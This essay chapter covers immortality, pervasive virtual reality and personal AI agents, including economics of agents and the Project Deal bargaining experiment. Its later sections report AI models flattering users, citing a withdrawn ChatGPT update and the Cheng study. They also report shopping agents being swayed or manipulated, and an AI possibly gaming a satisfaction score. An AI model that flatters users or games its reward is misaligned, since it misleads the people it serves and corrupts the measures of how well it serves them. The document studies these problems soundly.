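The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living for ever would be bad even for people in perfect health. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become cold and indifferent. In the end she refuses more of the elixir and dies.

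Williams thought death harms people who have unfulfilled categorical desires, his term for desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He objected to immortality because he thought these desires would eventually run out.

He argued that an endless life is desirable only if the person who lives on is me and the life fits the aims I have now. If my character stays the same, I will eventually have done everything that interests me and become bored. If it changes enough for me to keep finding new interests, the life no longer serves my present aims, and I have little reason to want it. Vinge's image of an immortal mind as a repeating tape loop describes the first outcome, and his expectation that an immortal would have to outgrow its old self leads to the second.

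The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that only some pleasures wear out. A person may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but can enjoy music, food, sex or friendship many times, as long as there are gaps between them. A long life with a mixture of these need not become dull. Williams's condition about present aims also seems too strict, since ordinary lives would fail it. Few adults still want what they wanted at seven, but they don't regret having grown up, because each change made sense at the time.

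Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama argue more broadly, in Aaron and Schwartz's summary, that life has its savour and value because it ends. But no biological treatment would make life endless, because accidents and infections would still kill people who never aged. Williams's argument also has little force against living to 150, since his example is a woman aged 342.

People who became bored could stop taking the treatment, as Elina Makropulos did. Capron expects this to raise new questions for doctors and courts, such as whether refusing the treatment is suicide and whether a carer who withholds it commits euthanasia.

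## Pervasive virtual reality

Virtual reality is a computer-generated environment that seems to surround the user and responds to the user's actions. The computer scientist Mel Slater distinguishes immersion, which is a property of the equipment, from presence, which is the user's feeling of being in the virtual place. A system is more immersive if it supplies more of what the user sees, hears and feels, and if the picture changes correctly when the user's head moves. People feel presence when, for example, they know they are standing on a carpet but cannot bring themselves to step off a virtual ledge.

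Virtual reality is pervasive if a large share of people spend much of their waking life in it. It can be immersive without being pervasive, as with flight simulators, which are very immersive but which hardly anyone spends the day in.

Augmented reality adds images to the user's real surroundings, as when glasses show directions on the street ahead. A game on an ordinary screen may have an elaborate virtual world, but the player still sees the room around the screen. An uploaded mind would be a computer copy of a person's brain, living in a simulation with no body outside it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) imagines online worlds such as Second Life populated by such copies. A virtual reality user, by contrast, still has a body that needs food, sleep and shelter, which limits how much of life can move into a virtual world.

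### Kurzweil's forecast

In *The Human Machine Merger*, a talk to computer-graphics researchers in July 2000, Kurzweil (2001) expected full immersion in sight and sound by 2009, with experimental body suits for touch. Going to a website would mean entering a virtual place, often with other people. In the interview *Ray Kurzweil*, he conceded that it might be frustrating to sit in a virtual café without being able to eat.

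The second stage, in 2030, would remove that problem because the nanobots would supply signals for all the senses. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and settle beside every sensory nerve fibre. Each would detect when a nearby neuron fires, and could make it fire or stop it from firing without touching it. When the user wanted the physical world, the nanobots would do nothing. Kurzweil thought they could also change emotions, and described a girl who found everything hilarious while surgeons stimulated one spot in her brain.

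His figures for miniaturisation help explain the date. He said technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and that engineers were then building wireless "smart dust" devices one millimetre across. Three decades at that rate would shrink them by a factor of about 176, to less than 0.006 millimetres across, slightly narrower than a red blood cell.

Devices that work in the brain have not shrunk as fast as Kurzweil predicted. In 2025 a team led by Cornell University reported a wireless implant that recorded brain activity in mice. It was about 70 thousandths of a millimetre wide and 300 long, while Kurzweil's rate implied a size of about 13 thousandths. The implant records signals from only one place and does not replace them. Even a device of the right size would need power and a way to communicate, and billions of them would have to stay in the brain's blood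 vessels without blocking any.

The first stage did not arrive by the date Kurzweil predicted. In the same talk, he also wrongly predicted that within a decade, by about 2010, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Both errors are reasons to doubt his date of 2030 for a technology that is much harder to build than a headset.

### Headsets, implants and generated worlds in 2026

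The headsets on sale in 2026 come closest to what Kurzweil expected in 2009. They reproduce sight and sound well but barely reproduce touch. Fewer people are buying them, and market researchers agree on this decline even though they count the devices differently. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) separates headsets that can also show the user's real room, such as Meta's Quest 3, from purely virtual ones. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) counts all virtual reality headsets together. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reports the research firm Omdia's total of 1.9 million devices for the first half of the year, and the split between headsets and glasses can be calculated from the shares it gives.

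| Figures from | Period in 2026 | Headsets, change in a year | Glasses, change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Second quarter | −22% (can show the room), −38% (purely virtual) | +80% |
| Counterpoint Research | Second quarter | −18% | +138% |
| Telecompaper | First half | −49% | +55% |

Part of the fall may be temporary, since few new models came out and Meta raised its headset prices in April because memory chips had become more expensive. But the growth in glasses is not growth in virtual reality. According to Counterpoint Research, 60% of the augmented-reality devices shipped were viewers for films and other media, so their owners mostly use them as portable screens.

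Manufacturers are moving the same way. Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026) quotes an Omdia analyst as saying that Meta, Apple, Samsung and Huawei have delayed or scaled back virtual reality headsets in favour of light glasses. Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) reports that shipments of smart glasses in the first quarter of 2026 were 167% higher than a year earlier. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) puts second-quarter shipments of smart eyewear at 3.5 million devices. People wear such glasses while they walk around and talk to others, which is close to what the dissenters in the 2008 survey of internet experts expected.

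Lack of money does not explain the slow adoption. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes both headsets and glasses, had lost almost $88 billion in total by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). In the third quarter it took in $443 million and lost $4.13 billion. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Meta now plans to release new virtual reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". Its next product, due in spring 2027, is a pair of virtual reality glasses for $1,300. According to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026), Meta expects the division's losses to fall from at least $18 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027.

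Virtual reality is far from pervasive. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* reports Omdia's forecast of 6.2 million headsets and glasses for the year, which looks high after the weak first half. If each device lasts three years and its owner uses it for an hour a day, about 19 million people would spend a sixteenth of their waking time wearing one. That is roughly one part in 7,000 of all human waking time.

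Virtual worlds on ordinary screens are far more popular than those viewed through headsets. Roblox, a platform where people play in worlds that other users have built, had about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. They averaged nearly three hours a day there, mostly on phones, tablets and computers.

Brain implants are much further from Kurzweil's second stage. The implant made by Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes and mainly reads the user's intended movements. Sending sensations into the nervous system is harder. PRIMA, a retinal implant with 378 light-sensitive pixels, let many patients with severe macular degeneration read letters again in a trial published in 2025. But a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the vision PRIMA provides is still much poorer than normal sight.

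AI has made faster progress on creating the content of virtual worlds. A detailed game world used to require years of work by artists and programmers. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a place that the user can explore immediately, at 24 frames a second. At launch, these places stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Such systems could give each user an endless supply of new surroundings, but they do not make headsets lighter or simulate the experience of eating.

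### Would people move much of their lives there?

Hutter thinks the move into virtual reality has started. He writes that people explored outwards for most of history but now increasingly explore virtual worlds. People can design those worlds as they like, while the places left to explore physically, in the deep sea and in space, are expensive to reach.

The economist Edward Castronova developed this idea in *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2007), using an analogy with migration. People emigrate when life looks better elsewhere and the journey is affordable. Virtual worlds get better every year and cost little to enter, so people will spend more time in them and less on work, shopping, family and public life. Even people who never enter a virtual world would notice fewer workers, taxpayers and volunteers.

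Castronova also expected virtual worlds to affect politics. Game designers compete to keep their players happy, so they give everyone a fair start, clear tasks and visible rewards for effort. People who spend their evenings in these games may find their jobs and governments badly designed by comparison. Some would withdraw from politics, and others would demand that governments run things more like a good game.

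In 2001 Castronova surveyed players of EverQuest, an online fantasy game set in a world called Norrath. About a fifth agreed that they lived in Norrath but regularly travelled outside it. The players volunteered for the survey, so the most devoted were probably over-represented, but the result still shows that a virtual world can feel like home even on an old computer screen.

An important weakness of the analogy with migration is that emigrants can earn a living in their new country, whereas most people in virtual worlds still depend on income from outside. If people work less because entertainment improves, they also have less money for rent. The exodus would therefore be largest among people with savings, public benefits or relatives to support them, unless AI made necessities very cheap.

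Some people may also value the physical world for itself. Kurzweil suggests that virtual reality could give people who will never climb Mount Everest the experience of being there. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a critical review of his 2024 book, replies that humans are "stubbornly attached" to physical reality. But a virtual Everest could take up people's time without replacing the mountain, as long as they preferred it to what they would otherwise have done that evening.

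### Video games and young men's working hours

The best evidence on whether better entertainment reduces work comes from video games. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021) compares 2004–07 with 2014–17, using a large American survey in which people record everything they did the previous day. It excludes full-time students under 25.

| Hours per week, men aged 21 to 30 | 2004–07 | 2014–17 |
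|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| All leisure | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| Computer leisure, including games | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Television, films and streaming | 17.4 | 15.8 |

Computer leisure increased by more than total leisure did. Men aged 31 to 55 spent 2.1 hours a week on it in both periods, and their paid work fell by only half an hour.

These figures do not show that games caused the fall in work, because men who lose their jobs have more free time and may spend it on games. To separate the two effects, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people divide up extra free time when they have it for reasons unrelated to games, such as a recession that hit some states and industries harder than others. They found that when young men's total leisure rose by 1%, their computer leisure rose by about 2.5%, compared with 1.4% for older men. They call computer leisure a "leisure luxury", by analogy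 with luxury goods, which people buy disproportionately more of as they get richer.

They then calculated how much more computer leisure there was than this pattern predicts, and how much the excess should have reduced work. In the main version of their model, the change in working hours N is:

Δln N = −J × (s/ε) × [Δln h − (β/β₀)Δln h₀]

Here h is time spent on computer leisure and h₀ is time spent eating, sleeping and on personal care, activities whose quality the researchers assume did not change. β and β₀ measure how strongly each responds to extra free time. The rest of the formula converts more enjoyable leisure into fewer hours of work. In that part, s is the share of leisure spent on computers, ε measures how strongly leisure responds to the value of time, and J measures how strongly work responds to wages.

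The calculation has three steps:

1. Time for eating, sleeping and personal care rose by 6.7%. Since β/β₀ is 3.3, computer leisure should have risen by about 22%. It actually rose by 60%, so the researchers attribute the other 38% to better technology.
2. Computer leisure was 7.8% of young men's leisure and ε was 1.19, so the improvement raised the value of their free time by 38% × 0.078/1.19, or 2.5%.
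3. This has the same effect on work as a wage cut of 2.5%. With J at 0.86, it reduces working hours by 2.2%.

A fall of 2.2% is about 50 minutes a week, nearly half of the decline in young men's work over the period and nearly three-quarters of the gap between their decline and older men's. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 4%. A working paper by Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) had given a range of 1.5% to 3.0%. The method gives a fall of only 0.8% for young women, who spend less of their leisure on computers, and no fall for older men.

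Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, used the same survey to criticise an earlier draft. He points out that young men mostly cut back on television to play more games, and that the total time they spent on the two fell slightly. The increase in gaming was also concentrated among men who lived with their parents, whose average rose from about two hours a week to more than six, while other young men still averaged under three. Kimbrough also found that men who had just left a job did not play significantly more than men with jobs, although they should have been especially keen players if games were drawing men out of work.

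Kimbrough thinks it became more socially acceptable for men in their early twenties, particularly those without jobs, to play games. He attributes the fall in employment mainly to weaker demand from employers. Aguiar and colleagues cannot rule out a change in norms, because their method counts any shift in average tastes as an improvement in technology. They do allow for weak demand, and attribute only about a tenth of the fall in young men's work during the 2007–09 recession to improvements in computer leisure. Kimbrough also cites the economists Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney, who object that the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

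Castronova was probably right that better virtual worlds can reduce work, but this study suggests that the effect has so far been small. It could grow as virtual worlds take up more of people's leisure. According to the formula, an improvement of the same size would reduce working hours by about 11% if people spent 40% of their leisure on the activity. This estimate is rough because the other quantities in the formula would probably change too.

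FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) cites the study to suggest that AI's main economic effect might at first be a leisure shock, a fall in hours worked because entertainment has become better or cheaper. Young men may not feel the full harm until later. Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star* reports that 67% of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2015, up from 46% in 2000. Erik Hurst, one of the study's four authors, worried about what would happen to them in their thirties and forties, when they would have little work experience and face weak demand for their labour.

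### Nozick's experience machine

Spending most of life in virtual reality might leave a person poor or lonely. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether anything would still be wrong with living this way if the person had enough money and was happier in virtual reality than anywhere else.

He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that its user seems to write a great novel or make a friend, while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Users choose their experiences in advance, and once inside they do not know that they are in a machine. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and that this is a problem for hedonism, the view that only pleasant experience makes a life go well. His argument needs five premises:

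1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine would be better for a person than an ordinary life with less pleasure in it.
2. People who understand the choice, and have no duties to others, will choose the life that they think is better for them.
3. Most people would refuse the machine.
4. They would refuse because they care about something besides their experiences, and not because of fear, habit or confusion.
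5. What people care about on reflection is good evidence of what makes a life go well.

Nozick suggested that people also want to do things, such as write a novel, and not merely feel as if they had done them. He thought they want to be a certain kind of person, and he doubted that someone floating in a tank could be brave or kind. He also thought they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

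Experiments on the argument have mostly tested the fourth premise. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by telling students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should want to leave. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% of the students chose to stay. The share was 50% when they were told they were really rich artists in Monaco, and 87% when they were told they were really prisoners. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because they prefer whatever life they already have.

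That preference, known as status quo bias, does not fully explain the responses. In the version with no information, 54% would have left the only life they remembered for one they knew nothing about, which is a strange choice for anyone who cares only about experience.

Dan Weijers (2014) first gave people a version of the experience machine thought experiment close to Nozick's, and 84% refused the machine. Many gave reasons that Nozick had asked readers to set aside, such as the risk that it might break down. To try to remove the influence of these reasons and of a preference for the status quo, Weijers then asked what a stranger should do who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his happiest moments in the machine. People split almost evenly. Neither the 84% refusal rate nor the even split is therefore good evidence about whether hedonism is true.

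### Chalmers on virtual life as real life

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that life in virtual reality can be as valuable as life outside it. His argument doesn't depend on hedonism, because he thinks virtual reality differs in important ways from Nozick's experience machine. Users of virtual reality know where they are, make their own choices instead of living through pre-programmed experiences, and can meet other people. In his view, their actions there are real, whether they write a novel or comfort a friend.

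He also argues that virtual objects are real. A virtual sword is a pattern of data in a computer, and this pattern exists and changes what other players see and do. It isn't a real sword, because a sword is made of metal and can cut flesh. But many important things don't depend on what they are made of, so a conversation or a promise in virtual reality is a real one. Kurzweil had made a similar point in his talk when he described the telephone as virtual reality for the ear and noted that an agreement made by phone is still an agreement.

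Some philosophers reply that virtual objects are more like characters in a story. On this view, the computer's data are real, but they only help users imagine a sword, much as ink on a page helps readers imagine a detective. The disagreement makes little difference to friendships and promises, which involve real people either way. It matters more for achievements, because a player who kills a virtual dragon has solved a puzzle but may not have done anything brave.

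Chalmers accepts that virtual life could lack some things of value, such as contact with nature and a physical body, and that people who care deeply about these have a reason to stay outside. A practical problem is that a virtual world's owner can close it. Disney closed the children's world Club Penguin in 2017, and its users could not prevent it. People who moved most of their lives into a company's virtual world would depend on that company for their homes, friends and reputations, more than most citizens depend on any firm now. Whatever one thinks about the nature of virtual objects, this dependence is a good reason to want legal rights for users, or worlds that no single company controls.

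### A universe for each person

Chalmers's defence relies on shared worlds, but Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving each person a separate one as a solution to a problem in AI safety. Even if a superintelligence could learn exactly what each person values, it would have to combine those values into one plan, and people want incompatible things. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Under Yampolskiy's proposal, the superintelligence would avoid having to combine values by running a simulated universe for each person and adjusting it to that person's wishes as they change.

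Yampolskiy describes two ways to live in a simulated universe. People could keep their bodies and experience the simulation while robots looked after them, or they could become uploaded minds. Uploading would make it easier to back people up or return them to an earlier memory, but a person who keeps a biological brain has a stronger claim to be the same person as before. Either way, users could undo decisions they regretted. He adds that if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe.

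This last claim is doubtful. The computers would still be in the physical world, and so would the superintelligence that divided energy among the universes. Yampolskiy himself lists the security of the physical world as an unsolved problem, along with people who want to control how others live and might try to sabotage those people's universes. He also admits it would be hard to measure how satisfied a user really was without giving the AI a way to manipulate the score.

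Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants of a personal universe could be characters with no inner life. A user who wanted to be loved would then be alone without knowing it if they had forgotten they were in a simulation, which Yampolskiy thinks is probably desirable. That would recreate the main features of Nozick's machine. If the characters were conscious, they would have wishes of their own, and the AI would again have to reconcile conflicting values. Yampolskiy's proposal would also allow a user to be a tyrant, so the AI would have to protect the characters from such a user.

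Yampolskiy allows two or more people to share a universe if they accept a common set of values, with a "divorce" option if they stop agreeing. Most people would probably want this, because much of what they value involves particular other people. But if a parent wants to live with a daughter who prefers a different universe, no simulation can grant that wish without deceiving the parent or overriding the daughter's choice. Personal universes would work best for preferences that involve nobody else, such as a taste for mountains.

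### Effects on users and proposed rules

The philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger published a code of conduct for virtual reality in 2016. They were concerned about experiments in which virtual reality changed how people behaved. In one from 2007, people given tall virtual bodies negotiated more aggressively than people given short ones. In another, some young children who had seen a virtual version of themselves swim with whales later remembered the swim as real.

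Madary and Metzinger's first rule for researchers is not to run experiments that they can foresee will cause serious or lasting harm. Researchers should also tell volunteers that virtual reality may influence them after they take off the headset, and that some of its risks are unknown. They should not exaggerate its medical benefits to patients. For the public, Madary and Metzinger wanted long-term studies of heavy use, especially by children, and of whether it makes the physical world or the user's body feel unreal. They also wanted rules on advertising and on the data that headsets collect.

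Virtual reality can change behaviour in useful ways. In trials, facing a feared object in virtual reality has helped people with phobias about as much as facing the real thing, and a therapist can produce a virtual spider or aeroplane whenever the patient is ready. But patients usually spend less than an hour at a time in a headset, so these trials provide little evidence about people who would spend the whole day in one.

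Verena Biener and colleagues (2022) tested longer use by asking volunteers to do their normal jobs in virtual reality for a week. Two people dropped out on the first day with problems such as nausea and migraine. The 16 who finished reported more frustration, anxiety and eye strain than in a week at an ordinary desk, and felt less productive, although they got somewhat more comfortable as the week went on. The researchers used a headset with a modest display, and a better one might cause less eye strain. Hardly anyone lives mostly in virtual reality, so nobody has followed a large group of such people for years.

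The concern about data has proved well founded. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues studied recordings from more than 50,000 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice virtual blocks in time to music. A computer could identify the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of head and hand movements. A user who chose a new name and body in a virtual world could still be recognised by how they move.

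## Personal artificial agents

By 2026, software that acts for each person was closer to existing than longevity escape velocity or pervasive virtual reality. Forecasters have used "agent" to mean several different things, so how close it was depends on the definition.

An assistant gives advice. It might compare phone contracts and leave the user to choose one and sign. An agent in the strict sense acts for the user, so it would take out the contract itself with the user's money. A companion is software that people talk to for company. A digital double imitates a particular person, to speak for them or predict what they would do. The same chatbot can be both an assistant and a companion, but its mistakes matter differently in each role. For example, users can ignore an assistant's bad advice but have to undo an agent's bad purchase.

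Digital doubles already work quite well for some purposes. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The doubles matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own when they repeated the survey two weeks later.

An artificial double of a person may be accurate enough for an opinion poll but not for choosing a spouse. The economist Annie Liang (2025) modelled a personality as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a double as a copy with a small error in each dimension. With enough dimensions, these errors add up, and people in the model find a better partner, on average, by meeting two candidates in person than by letting their doubles search an unlimited pool of other doubles.

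In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the same difficulty to affect which tasks people hand over to agents. A house seller mainly cares about price and speed, which are easy to explain, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and may not know all of them in advance.

### From OLIVER to the digital butler

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who both ran computing research for the US Defense Department in the 1960s, described a personal agent in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). They named it OLIVER after the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge. It would take notes on what its owner read and bought, learn which friends mattered most, and handle much of the owner's online contact with other people.

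In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, compared the ideal agent to a well-trained English butler who answers the phone, knows when to disturb his employer, and may tell a white lie on the employer's behalf.

Pattie Maes, also at the Media Lab, built working versions. In 1994 she described programs that tracked how a person handled email or meetings and predicted that person's next action. The user set two confidence thresholds. The program acted by itself when its confidence in a prediction was above the higher threshold, made a suggestion when it was between the two, and did nothing when it was below the lower one. Shahidi and colleagues still list the choice between acting and deferring as a central design problem.

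Maes told Edge that some agents need no intelligence of their own. Her laboratory was working most actively on software that let people benefit from solutions found by others with the same problem, an early form of the recommendation software online shops now use. In 1996 she and Anthony Chavez built Kasbah, a marketplace where each user's agent bought or sold goods by adjusting its price over time. The agents could do little else because they followed a few fixed rules. They could not, for example, discuss whether a bicycle needed new tyres.

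### Lanier's objection

In 1995 the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He expected advertisers to learn to bribe or hack agents, and he thought an agent's crude picture of its owner's interests would narrow what the owner got to see. But his main objection was that people would simplify themselves to suit their agents. He thought this would happen in five steps:

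1. People defer to a program because others have told them it is smart and autonomous.
2. They start to think of the program as a person.
3. They then start to think of themselves as being like a computer.
4. They limit themselves to the categories the program can handle, without noticing what they have lost.
5. An agent makes this worse because it contains a model of its user, and the user drifts into behaviour that fits the model.

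Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners took notes in ways that made the device look clever. This part of the objection is weaker now, because people had to adapt to the Newton's limited abilities, whereas current agents accept almost any instruction in ordinary language. The first step does not depend on clumsy software, though. People have better reasons to defer to a more capable program, and they may then stop checking whether its model of them is accurate.

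Lanier would have accepted a program that let users read and edit its profile of them, but said such a program would no longer be an agent. That definition of an agent is too narrow. A client can give a lawyer detailed instructions, correct the lawyer's mistakes and still leave the lawyer to negotiate. An editable profile would meet much of Lanier's objection while still letting the program act for its users.

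### What agents do in 2026

Agents are most established in software development. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, cite a projection that one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, will write more than 20% of public code changes on the hosting site GitHub by the end of 2026. They also note that several people's agents can now add dishes to a shared order on the delivery service DoorDash. Their experiments use tasks that current models can handle alone, such as booking clinic appointments, arranging trips and managing a computing budget.

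Advice is the best-measured consumer use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain. These figures do not measure how many would let an agent spend their money, which requires much more trust than asking a question.

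### Why cheap agents make small trades worthwhile

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market is costly. People have to find a partner, agree on terms and make sure the other side keeps to them. These transaction costs consist mostly of people's time.

Suppose a seller would accept $20 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $32. The trade would create $12 of value, whatever price they agree on. If arranging it takes $20 worth of effort, trading would leave them $8 worse off in total, so they do not trade. If agents can arrange it for $1, the buyer and seller gain $11 in total, and the trade becomes worthwhile.

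Agents can also improve trades that would have happened anyway. Suppose a homeowner needs a repair, and contractors' prices reflect their costs and are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The lowest of n quotes will average 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars. If each quote takes $4 of the homeowner's time, the homeowner spends least overall by getting four, and the best will average $120. If an agent can get a quote for four cents, the best number is 49, and the lowest quote will average $102. Including the cost of searching, the homeowner's average total cost falls from $136 to about $104.

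Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets where people already hire human agents, such as property and recruitment. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who sell houses every week, and an agent could supply the missing experience. Agents can also bargain for months, since the delay uses only computing time. A job applicant might hesitate to ask about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asked about every policy, the question would reveal nothing about the applicant.

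Even if personal agents make it easier to find and compare prices, prices will not necessarily converge. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare, or by charging each customer as much as that customer's agent reveals they would pay.

### When everyone's agent applies, bids and complains

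In the repair example, contractors prepare 49 quotes for each job instead of four. If each quote takes $3 of work, the extra 45 cost them $135, over four times what the homeowner saves. The homeowner's agent has no reason to consider this cost. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and they expect it wherever agents make requests easy to send while answering them still takes a lot of work.

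This problem already exists in hiring. In a large experiment on an online job market, Emma Wiles and colleagues found that software help with résumés made applicants about 8% more likely to be hired. Such software helps an applicant whose rivals lack it, but employers have no more jobs to fill when everyone has it. In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier.

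Few people will spend an hour pursuing a $12 refund, and some companies profit from that. Personal artificial agents would pursue every such claim, which would make companies pay what they owe. The agents would also pursue weak claims, and a court or ombudsman with a fixed staff would have to separate the valid claims from the weak ones.

Fees can prevent excessive requests. If contractors charged $3 per quote, the homeowner's agent would ask for five instead of 49. Shahidi and colleagues discuss similar charges for posting on social media, and note that the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for each visit. Fees would work well for repair quotes, but in hiring they would burden unemployed people most, so a limit on the number of applications would be fairer. Neither fees nor limits are necessary where software can answer requests as easily as it sends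 them.

Agents can also interfere with one another because they are so alike. Lanier warned that agents would have more in common than people do, and *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) supports this. In the experiment, groups of nine agents shared resources that could complete up to eight jobs. When all nine saw the same information, agents running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs. Giving each agent a different number in its instructions raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Different numbers also raised the average for agents running on Gemini, from 5.04 to 7.25. Agents running on a third model, Haiku, all chose the same resource in every condition.

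The different numbers barely changed how often agents chose the most popular resource overall, but spread those choices more evenly between groups. People's choices spread out in a similar way without planning, because people wake at different times and have different habits. If millions of people use the same few models, designers may have to add this variety deliberately.

### Whose interests an agent serves

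A capable agent may still not act in its user's interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Amazon's own shopping agent would have detailed information about Amazon's products, but might not show users that another shop sells the same kettle for less. A bring-your-own agent is less likely to favour Amazon, so platforms may try to exclude it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on the site for Amazon's customers.

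An agent that users bring themselves may still not act in their interest, since few people will build their own and most will depend on a company that provides one. Shahidi and colleagues think providers may offer agents free and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. A user would then find it hard to tell whether the agent recommended a hotel because the hotel was good or because it had paid.

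Flattery is a subtler failure because users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants trusted the flattering answers more and rated them as better. Companies that train or sell agents according to users' ratings therefore have an incentive to make agents that flatter. If an owner overprices an old car at $9,000, an agent that agrees with the price will please the owner at first, but the car won't sell.

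Sellers may also find ways to influence an agent directly. Shahidi and colleagues expected rational agents to resist most advertising and nudges, but *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites several studies that found systematic biases in what AI agents buy, and one in which agents overspent and agreed to unreasonable deals. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents favoured the first offer so strongly that a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. With an agent like that, the homeowner would get little benefit from most of the 49 quotes.

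### Experiments with agents that bargain

In the most realistic test so far, reported in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without checking with the employees.

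In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The median price across all the trials was $12, so many of these were trades that people rarely bother to arrange. Of the survey respondents, 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, the short interviews left gaps, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. One used its then-best model, Claude Opus 4.5, for everybody, as the real market did. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median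 price. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

Hardly anyone noticed the loss. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no real preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The 2006 survey of internet experts included a question about unrecognised dangers from autonomous technology in security, whereas this loss occurred in a friendly market among colleagues.

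The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better deals. But tests of other models also suggest that stronger models bargain better, and that using a cheap agent can be more dangerous than using none. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared nine models that bargained as buyers and suppliers, with 60 negotiations per model in each version of the test. In one version, at least one side accepted a loss in 22.4% of the deals made by the weakest models, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best.

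The effect of a user's instructions is less clear. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by contestants. They found that warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the instructions for their own agents. The results varied more than when people bargained directly.

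These findings may be compatible, because in Project Deal Anthropic turned each interview into instructions, which probably removed much of the difference between people who write good prompts and people who don't. If so, a short interview could make up for a user's lack of skill at writing prompts, though it would not make up for a weaker model.

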